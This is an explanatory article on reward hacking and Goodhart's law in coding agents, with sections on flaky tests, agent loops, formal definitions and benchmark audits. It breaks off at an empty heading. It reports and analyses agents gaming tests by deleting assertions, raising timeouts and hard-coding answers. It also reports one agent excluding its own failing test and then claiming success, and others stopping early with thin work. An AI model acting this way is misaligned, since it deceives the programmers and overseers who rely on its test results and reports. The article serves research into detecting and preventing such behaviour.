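# Reward hacking and Goodhart's law in coding agents that loop on flaky tests

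## The coding agent, its tests and the loop between them

A coding agent is a language model that works on a program by calling tools to read files, edit them and run commands, and it gets the output back as text. When a programmer asks one to fix a bug, they usually check the result by running the program's tests. Passing tests then serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the programmer's goal of a working program. An agent can sometimes make the tests pass without fixing anything, for instance by weakening a test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the task. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once someone optimises it as a target. Test failures can also mislead. Flaky tests both pass and fail on the same code, so an agent that keeps editing until everything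 passes may spend its whole run on a failure that its edits did not cause.

A unit test is a short piece of code that checks one part of a program in isolation. It might call the function that computes a discounted price, pass in a price of 100 and a discount of 20 per cent, and fail unless the answer is 80. A project's test suite contains unit tests and larger tests that run several parts of the program together. A run of the suite is called green if every test passes and red if any fails.

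Many projects use continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds and tests each change before it joins the shared code. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, call one such run on GitHub's service a "build". A developer can rerun a build without changing any code. At Google in 2016, every test in a project had to pass before a programmer could submit a change, and again before a release (Micco, *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, 2016), so a failing test blocked work whatever caused the failure.

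### How the loop runs

The harness, the software around the model, runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that runs the tests. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests", in which the agent runs the suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the suite again. A trajectory is the full record of such a run, including every tool call and its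 result.

This design doesn't require the tests to pass before a run ends. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that a run on an ordinary request ends when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context, so an agent can stop while tests are still failing. It can also run for a very long time. Bolin notes that a single turn could make hundreds of tool calls and exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Harnesses deal with this by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost in the process. An instruction such as "Do not change the tests" could be lost this way, even though it needs to apply for the whole run.

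Suppose an online shop has a bug in its payment code that charges customers full price even when they enter a discount code. A programmer asks an agent to fix it. The test suite contains a discount test, which fails every time until someone fixes the bug. It also contains a timeout test, which sends a payment to a simulated bank and fails unless the shop finishes handling the reply within two seconds. Handling the reply takes a fraction of a second on a quiet machine, but occasionally takes more than two seconds on a busy one. The agent corrects the faulty line and runs the suite. The discount test passes, but the timeout test fails because the machine is busy. Since the agent has just edited payment code, it could reasonably guess that its edit caused the failure.

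### False failures, false passes and flaky tests

A check is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects the agent's work. In a false failure, the check rejects correct work, as the timeout test did here. In a false pass, it accepts defective work. If the discount test only ever tries a 20 per cent code, an agent could write a function that always takes off 20 per cent, and the suite would pass even though the shop mischarges every customer whose code gives a different discount. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes whether a check ran reliably on the intended code from whether its result can separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. The timeout test has the first problem, because a busy machine interferes with its running, while the discount test runs reliably but is too weak to catch the defect.

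*On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) formally defines flakiness. If a test is run $n$ times on the same code, let $r_i = 1$ if run $i$ passes and $r_i = 0$ if it fails, crashes or times out. The test is flaky if $0 < \sum r_i < n$, meaning that it has passed at least once and failed at least once. Whether a test counts as flaky therefore depends on how many times it is run, and a test that fails once in a thousand runs will usually pass every time in thirty.

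The usual causes are mundane:

- Timing: a test waits two seconds for a reply that nearly always comes sooner.
- Concurrency: two threads update the same balance, and the total depends on which finishes first.
- Shared state: a test counts events in a variable that it never sets back to zero, so the second run starts from the wrong number.
- Test order: a test reads a customer record that another test creates, and fails when it happens to run first.
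- Network: a test downloads a table of exchange rates and the connection drops.
- Randomness: a test draws 10,000 random numbers and expects a statistic of them to equal exactly 250.
- Unordered results: a database query returns the right rows, but in an order that the database does not guarantee.

A flaky test can be right when it fails. If the shop's own code occasionally locks up for three seconds under load, the timeout test gives the same mixture of passes and failures, but the failures are correct and the passes miss the bug. Micco makes this point about Google's practice of quarantining flaky tests, which can hide a real bug.

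Some failures that the agent did not cause still occur on every run. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) distinguishes these from flaky failures. For example, if a library that the shop depends on disappears from its server, the suite fails every time no matter what anybody edits, so rerunning it would not show that the agent's change was not the cause.

Reading the test is not much help either. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to identify flaky tests from their Java and Python code. On one of the two test collections, the best combination of model and prompt scored about 0.27, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. That collection is hard because its "stable" examples are repaired flaky tests, which can look nearly identical to flaky ones. But the researchers also examined 50 flaky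 tests by hand and concluded that the code often lacks the necessary information. The cause may be in a helper function elsewhere. An agent that reads only the timeout test sees a two-second limit but cannot tell how busy the machine was.

### How common flaky failures are

The share of builds that are flaky depends heavily on the denominator. Ge and Zhang collected 4,879,460 builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024, and found reruns for 155,488 of them, or 3.2%. They set aside 102,878 that were rerun only because a maintainer had to approve a newcomer's build before it could start. Of the remaining 52,610, they found that 35,634 were flaky, which is 67.73% of that group but 0.7% of all builds. Multiplying 67.73% by 3.2% gives about 2.2%, which is too high because the 3.2% includes the builds they set aside.

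The 0.7% is a lower bound, because a flaky build can be identified only if somebody reruns it. The 67.73% covers only builds that developers chose to rerun, presumably often because the failure already looked suspicious, so it isn't the chance that any given red build is flaky. Even counting only rerun builds, 1,005 of the projects (51%) had at least one flaky build. Flaky tests accounted for 65% of the flaky failures and network trouble for another 16%, so a good part of the problem lies outside the tests.

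*Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020), an older study of a different service, found that 56,522 of 3,286,773 builds (1.7%) were restarted. The rate in the GitHub data is 1.1% after excluding approval reruns, so there is no sign here that developers now rerun more often.

According to Micco's May 2016 figures for Google, about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, almost 16% of tests had some flakiness, and about 84% of the changes from pass to fail observed after submission involved a flaky test. A separate Google count found that only 1.65% of all tests were flaky, but 25.46% of tests that use an Android emulator were. The gap between 16% and 1.65% probably reflects different definitions or periods of observation.

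The 84% is the number most relevant to an agent looking at a new failure. It is much higher than the figure *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* cites for Travis CI, where 18% of suite runs failed and only 13% of those failures were flaky. Google's number comes from tests that run after submission, when earlier testing has already caught most of the genuine breakages. If real breakages turn up in one test result in 5,000 and false failures in one in 1,000 (invented numbers), then five out of six new failures are false. A failure "involving a flaky test" may still be genuine, and Micco says that people at Google commonly ignored legitimate failures in flaky tests. An agent halfway through an edit is closer to the Travis CI case. It has often just broken something, so it should start from the assumption that the failure is probably real.

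Small false-failure rates add up over a large suite. If each of 1,000 independent tests fails falsely 0.1% of the time, the chance that all of them pass on correct code is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so 63% of suite runs fail with nothing wrong. Concentrating the false failures in fewer tests barely helps, since 100 tests that each fail falsely 1% of the time also give 63%.

Flaky tests often don't fail independently, however. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of flaky tests fail as part of a cluster, with a mean of 13.5 tests per cluster, because they share a root cause such as an unreliable connection. If the 1,000 tests came in 100 groups of ten that always failed together, only about 10% of suite runs would fail, but each failed run would have at least ten failures. An agent would see false failures less often, but they would look much more like serious damage from its last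 edit.

### Tests that agents write

Agents also write tests, some of which may be flaky. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agent-proposed changes with 24,941 from changes by humans. A script searched the Python files for patterns that often go with flakiness, such as fixed delays, random numbers and file access. The resulting "candidate rate" was 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for humans.

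The script counts indicators per file, and the shares for individual patterns are far too small to add up to 44%, so the 44% and 30% do not appear to be percentages of tests, although the paper defines the rate that way at one point. In an agent sample of the same size as the human one, random and other non-deterministic calls appeared in 5.2% of agent files and 3.1% of human files, file access in 4.4% and 3.5%, and fixed delays in 1.4% and 1.9%. The script also recognised assertions, the statements that compare a result with its expected value, in 16% of the agent files and 7% of the human ones, so the two sets of files may differ in more than who wrote them. A pattern is also only a hint of flakiness, since a test can open a file and still be stable. Jhanglani and colleagues describe a second stage, in which they would run 1,000 flagged tests from each group 100 times, but they report no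 result from it, so it is unknown how many of the candidates are flaky.

The database study by Berndt and colleagues did run the tests, including 30 runs of each existing test. It used two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to extend the test files of four database systems. The table shows flaky tests among all existing tests and among the generated tests that passed.

| System | Existing tests | GPT-4o | Mistral |
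|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 5 of 1,678 (0.3%) | 6 of 1,773 (0.3%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.6%) | 1 of 550 (0.2%) | 4 of 560 (0.7%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 (under 0.01%) | 6 of 52,276 (0.01%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 (0.07%) | 47 of 100,794 (0.05%) |

The generated tests were flakier in most of these comparisons, though not for GPT-4o on MySQL, and most of the counts are too small to support firm conclusions. The DuckDB result is the clearest, and it has a simple explanation: 72 of the 115 flaky tests, all of them for DuckDB, relied on rows coming back in a particular order without having the database sort them. Each model wrote its tests from a single prompt and got no results from running them, so an agent that reruns its own new tests might catch some of these.

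Another experiment is more relevant to agents that work in an existing project. Berndt and colleagues took the existing SAP HANA and MySQL tests, added an assertion that fails half the time, and asked the models for more tests. About two thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests contained that assertion. A model given flaky tests as examples is therefore liable to add more of them. The researchers advise developers to repair flaky tests before asking a model for new ones.

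## Goodhart's law applied to a test suite

### Goodhart's statement and Strathern's

Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, stated his law in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had set targets for money supply growth because past data linked it to the rest of the economy, but those links then broke down. In a recollection reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart says that the oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. He concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line". The usual reference is a later reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

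The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers usually credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trace it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, which Strathern cites.

Goodhart claims only that a relationship between two quantities tends to collapse, while Strathern makes an unqualified claim about any measure that an institution uses to judge performance. For a test suite, Goodhart's version predicts that passing will be a less reliable sign of working code among changes that an agent edited until they passed than it was in the project's past, whereas Strathern's implies that passing is no longer good evidence that the code works.

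Neither version implies that the code gets worse. Suppose an agent faces ten failing tests, fixes the bugs behind eight of them and deletes the other two tests. The program is better, although a passing suite is now weaker evidence that the code works. The stronger claim, that optimising a proxy always harms the goal, needs a separate argument.

### Four ways for a pass to lose its meaning

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and note that these don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. In their model, a "regulator" cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a metric $M$, and accepts anything whose $M$ reaches a threshold. Here the regulator is the programmer, $G$ is working payment code, $M$ is the number of passing tests, and the threshold is every test passing.

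In regressional Goodhart, anyone who selects for a high $M$ also selects for the error in $M$. Suppose the agent writes several versions of the code that handles the bank's reply, some of which lock up under load. It runs the suite once on each version and keeps one that passes. The timeout test passes partly because the code is fast and partly because the machine happens to be lightly loaded, so the version the agent keeps is, on average, slower than one would expect from its pass.

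Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between $M$ and $G$ doesn't hold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for. The discount test has a similar limit because it checks only one 20 per cent code. When people write discount functions, the ones that pass are usually correct, because hardly anybody would ignore the customer's code and always take off 20 per cent. An agent that tries anything that might pass the test can write code that people normally wouldn't. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the change in behaviour is sharp and therefore hard to anticipate.

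A passing test is a sign of correct code because correct code causes tests to pass. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the sign without changing the cause, as when a teacher alters students' grades instead of improving their learning. The agent could delete the line that checks for a price of 80, or raise the timeout test's limit from two seconds to sixty. Machine load also affects the result, so the agent could move the test to a less busy machine. Any of these edits might be a proper repair if the test were wrong, so the edit alone doesn't show whether the agent cheated.

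In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own goal exploits the regulator's reliance on the metric. In the standard example, which may be untrue, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Developers who train an agent by rewarding passing tests create a similar incentive. The agent might write payment code that detects the simulated bank and skips the slow steps for it, so the suite passes even though those steps still delay real customers.

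These categories fit software loosely in several places. A test suite has a maximum score, so "extreme" has to refer to unusual code rather than an unusually high score. A weak test also differs from random noise because it misses the same defect on every run, so rerunning it would not help. Deleting an assertion is causal Goodhart if one views the agent as the programmer's tool, but adversarial if one views it as pursuing passes as its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about their teacher example, which counts as causal only when the teacher is the regulator.

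### How far a noisy score overstates quality

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that the true quality $X$ of an agent's patches (its proposed changes) follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The programmer observes $M = X + Z$, where $Z$ is independent normal noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao and colleagues give the general formula for the expected true quality of a patch with observed score $m$:

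$$E[X \mid M=m] = E[X] + \left(m - E[X] - E[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

For an observed score of 2, this gives $0 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. Symmetry gives the same answer, because $X$ and $Z$ have the same distribution and sum to 2, so each contributes 1 on average. The patch is still probably good, since its true quality has about a 92% chance of being above average, but it has only about an 8% chance of reaching the observed 2.

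Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality. A patch with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, so the programmer should still choose the top scorer but expect only half its score in quality. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Discounting the scores leaves the ranking unchanged if every patch has the same noise, but can reverse it if the noise differs. For example, a patch that scores 1.5 on a more precise measurement, with noise variance 0.25, has an expected quality of $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$, while the patch that scored 2 has an expected quality of only 1.

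Real suites mostly give pass or fail, but a similar discount applies. A pass is much weaker evidence that a patch is correct on a task where the agent rarely succeeds. For example, a suite might pass 90% of correct patches and 30% of defective ones (invented numbers). If half of an agent's patches are correct, 45 correct and 15 defective patches pass out of every 100, so 75% of the passing patches are correct. If the task is so hard that only a tenth of the patches are correct, 9 correct and 27 defective patches pass, so only 25% of the passing patches are correct.

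The reassuring conclusion about top scorers depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. With normal errors, it finds only a weak Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large goal values, and among the top scores a higher measure goes with a lower goal. A test suite could produce something like this. Suppose five out of 1,000 candidate patches pass every test properly, and ten crash the test runner in a way that it reports as "no failures". Two thirds of the perfect scores then come from crashes, and a patch that passes 98% of the tests may be a better choice than one with a perfect score.

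### Reward models that developers optimise too far

Gao and colleagues' study of reward models is the best-known evidence that a proxy can rise while the goal falls. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of answers using its "gold" scores, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised GPT-3-type language models against the proxies.

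They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates change the language model itself. As optimisation increased, the proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold scores fitted

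$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. In the best-of-$n$ formula the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

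Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise cannot explain the fall in quality, since expected quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy would reward length even past the point where it helps. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

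These results are from 2022. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial behaviour because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems. Current coding agents are far more capable, so they may not follow the same formulas.

Later work has confirmed the general shape but made some details less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results don't establish that the logarithmic form is the right one.

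Gao and colleagues also couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain from optimisation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is here the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, allowing more optimisation doesn't raise this ceiling. More data raises it slowly: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million adds only about 40%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula limits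 the possible gain and does not give the depth of any later fall.

None of these experiments used a software test suite as the proxy. Jarmak draws the rising and falling curves for evaluations of coding agents, but her diagram is a schematic and isn't based on measurements. She also reports 1,750 trajectories from four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check accepted only 44% of it. That gap is large, but the results don't show whether more optimisation would widen it.

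### When optimising a proxy does not end badly

Optimising a proxy harder and harder does not always make the true reward fall, contrary to the strong reading of Goodhart's law. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random, mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying accuracy, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure doesn't estimate the risk for a test suite.

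Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving from the interior in the proxy's direction raises both. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward.

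The payment task has a rough counterpart. At first, the obvious way to make more tests pass is to fix the discount code, which also helps customers. Once the only failing test is the flaky timeout test, and the machine is at fault, no change to the payment code will reliably make it pass. Workarounds such as skipping the test will clear the failure, but they do nothing for customers. By this analogy, the danger is greatest once the agent has fixed everything it can, even if the tests were a good guide until then.

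Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive a rule for early stopping. Suppose developers know the true reward points at most $\theta$ degrees away from the proxy. Moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at $\cos\varphi$ times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the true reward lies a further $\theta$ away on the other side, so the movement lowers the true reward once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when $\cos\varphi$ drops below $\sin\theta$. Developers should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. For $\theta = 30°$, that threshold is half the maximum.

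This rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle $\theta$ could start to fall. It also fails if the developers underestimate $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a costly but trustworthy evaluation such as expert judgment. For code, that could mean careful review or held-out tests that the agent cannot see. Their theorem covers the training of a policy, but it gives no guarantee for a limit on attempts within one coding task, since an agent can delete a test even if it has only one attempt.

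An alternative is to limit how far behaviour moves from a policy that people already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r$ over the behaviour of such a "base policy", and speak of reward hacking when optimisation leaves the true reward below the base policy's. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the improvements over the base policy, each in standard deviations. They prove that

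$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ term measures how much more often the new policy reaches its states and actions than the base policy does. It is 1 if they are on average twice as common under the new policy. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy improvement of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$. A proxy improvement of 0.5 gives a lower bound of $-0.125$, which does not guarantee any improvement. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does something that the base policy never does. For example, if the base policy is the behaviour of programmers who never delete a failing test, the theorem guarantees nothing for an agent that sometimes deletes one.

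Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for moving away from the base policy in five environments. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. True reward was about −72,600 for the base policy and −599,000 after optimising the proxy without a penalty. The best penalty raised it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalty improved true reward only from the base policy's −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. The penalty results are for the best of several strengths, which would be harder for developers to choose if they couldn't measure the true reward.

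In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a language model's true reward was 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 9.16 under unrestricted optimisation. The two findings are compatible, since early stopping would also avoid most of the damage from unrestricted optimisation.

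The choice of what to penalize matters more when an agent takes many steps. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step still led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on individual actions did not capture this and failed to improve on the base policy, whereas a penalty that also counted the resulting states worked. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the same difference to matter for language models that use tools over many turns. For example, a coding agent could raise the timeout test's limit by half a second after each failure. No single edit would look unusual, but after a hundred failures the test would allow 52 seconds.

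## What counts as reward hacking, and what does not

### Hackable rewards

Some of the ways an agent could get the payment tests to pass are cheating and others are proper repairs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition in this area, but it classifies pairs of reward functions, not the behaviour of agents. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

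$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The pair is unhackable if no switch does this.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom equally but leaves out the kitchen, it is unhackable with respect to the owner's preferences. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two clean. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave out details if all of them together matter less than any one thing it includes. A test suite that checks the discount but not whether the payment goes through falls far short of this condition.

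The robot's policies involve no randomness. Skalse and colleagues also consider the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random. They prove that every pair of reward functions is hackable over this set unless one function is trivial, meaning every policy earns the same under it, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

The proof relies on expected reward being linear, so choosing between two policies by coin toss gives the average of their expected rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can do nothing, fix some discount codes or fix all of them, and that these options are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the shop and score 0, 2 and 3 on the tests. Both measures rank the three options in the same order. But a coin toss between doing nothing and fixing everything averages 1.5 on both, which is less than the partial fix scores on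 the tests (2) but more than the partial fix is worth to the shop (1).

For a real agent, the theorem means that a test suite which simplifies the programmer's goal can't be safe against every possible behaviour, even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. But it doesn't establish how likely an agent is to find a harmful switch between policies, or how much damage would follow. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about how optimisation proceeds, and they call their definitions conservative. They also show that any finite set of policies allows some non-trivial unhackable pair, although a given test suite and goal needn't form one.

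The definition is more informative when it is applied to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to two, a newly trained policy and a reference. The new policy then counts as reward hacking if it scores higher than the reference on the proxy but lower on the true reward. For a coding agent, developers could estimate the true reward with held-out tests.

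Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability too restrictive, and add that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. If a developer rewarded an agent for writing as many lines as possible, the resulting bad code would be due to the choice of reward. The formal definition also does not distinguish cheating from accidents. An agent that fixes the discount but unknowingly breaks refunds, which no test covers, has also raised the proxy and may have lowered the true reward.

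### Training and run time

People use "reward hacking" both for exploits a model learns in training and for exploits it finds during a single task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, separates the two. In training, developers might reward a model for passing tests and update its weights accordingly. If the tests accept bad work, the model can learn to exploit them and carry that behavior into later tasks. At run time, the weights are fixed and there may be no reward, but the agent may still arrive at an edit that games a particular test by reading the output and trying something else.

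Reward hacking during training and hacking at run time are probably connected. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and finds much more run-time hacking in R1-Zero, the one trained with reinforcement learning. But a model that was never rewarded for passing tests might still delete one if its instructions say that everything must pass. The remedies also differ. Locking the test files prevents that deletion in one task but does not change the model's tendencies. Repairing the tests used in training does not correct a model that has already learned to exploit them.

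Researchers also use the term reward tampering for when an agent corrupts the process that produces the reward. An agent would be tampering if it edited the discount test, but not if it wrote a function that always takes off 20 per cent, which would exploit a weakness in the test without changing it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary between it and other reward hacking imprecise.

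### Passes that the agent did not earn

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 trajectories in which agents passed a benchmark task. It calls a pass legitimate if the solution shows the ability the task was meant to measure, and unearned otherwise. An unearned pass counts as a violation, meaning reward hacking, only if the trajectory shows three things: a concrete way around the evaluation or a misrepresentation of the work, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade.

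A script first flags suspicious signs, such as commands that read the repository's history. A language model then labels the trajectory, and a second model challenges the label. If the two disagree, a third model chooses the label. Two researchers labelled 39 trajectories by hand and agreed on 31. The automatic labels matched all 31, but these were the cases clear enough for both researchers to agree on, so the match is weak evidence of accuracy on harder ones.

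Counting each task once for each model and benchmark, Luo and colleagues found 196 violations and 117 other unearned passes, so more than a third of the unearned passes lacked sufficient evidence of deliberate exploitation. In one of these, an agent passed after writing seven working tests in a new file, although the grading rubric required an existing file. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 committed a violation after its own change made a clean-up test fail. It acknowledged that its change was the cause, then ran a narrower set of tests that excluded the failing one and announced that the tests had passed.

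An honest mistake and a weak test often occur together, when the agent misunderstands something and the test that should have caught the error is missing. Unlike in the Opus case, the agent doesn't know its work is wrong, but this is hard to establish from outside. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, therefore judge by the agent's commands. Their benchmark has 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and grades the results on hidden cases. They count an exploit attempt if the commands show the agent pursuing the score without doing the engineering, for example by searching for the random seeds behind the hidden cases. The agent's stated reasoning can support a count, but they never require it, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models.

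Language models reviewed all 2,912 trials, and people checked each counted finding. The review found exploit attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. Eight attempts earned some reward, and the researchers set those scores to zero. In the ten least clear-cut of the 38 trials, the agent had to write a program that turns drawings into three-dimensional models, and its program returned stored copies of the public examples. The researchers also listed eleven borderline cases that they did not count, such as taking measurements with an edited copy of a checker. Because the human checks covered the findings, they reduce the risk of false accusations more than the risk of missed exploits.

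These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues. Cole and colleagues count attempts that the grader blocked or the agent reversed, and record false claims of success separately. Luo and colleagues examine only passes, don't count an attempt that had no effect on the grade, and treat some false claims as violations.

In OWE-Bench, defective work that passed the available checks was much more common than recognised cheating. On its eight software tasks, about one attempt in seven (roughly 130 of 896) passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. The audit found 38 exploit attempts across all 26 tasks, so most of these false passes can't be hacks that it recognised. The two can be hard to tell apart, though. The audit counts Gemini 4 Argon's hard-coded shortcuts for public functions as exploits, while a separate failure analysis describes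 GPT-6.1 Sol's shortcuts for the practice programs in the same task as a failure to test more widely.

Stopping early with thin work is a separate case. Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes agents that speculate about which tests an evaluator will run, write a couple of easy ones, and stop as soon as these pass. They don't change any assertions or hard-code any answers. Fu attributes this to reward seeking, a term from OpenAI and Apollo Research for how far a model forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. Reward seeking doesn't have to involve a loophole, and an agent may also exploit a loophole out of learned habit, without thinking about a grader. Fu's account is one practitioner's observation and doesn't measure how often agents stop early in this way.

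Whether poor work counts as reward hacking depends on what determines the score. Fu gives an example from Google DeepMind's MONA research in which an agent writes a test that checks that a function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. This is reward hacking if the agent's own tests decide whether it succeeds, because the agent has made the target trivial. If hidden tests decide, the agent probably gains nothing and has only done poor work.

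### Intent, effect and disclosure

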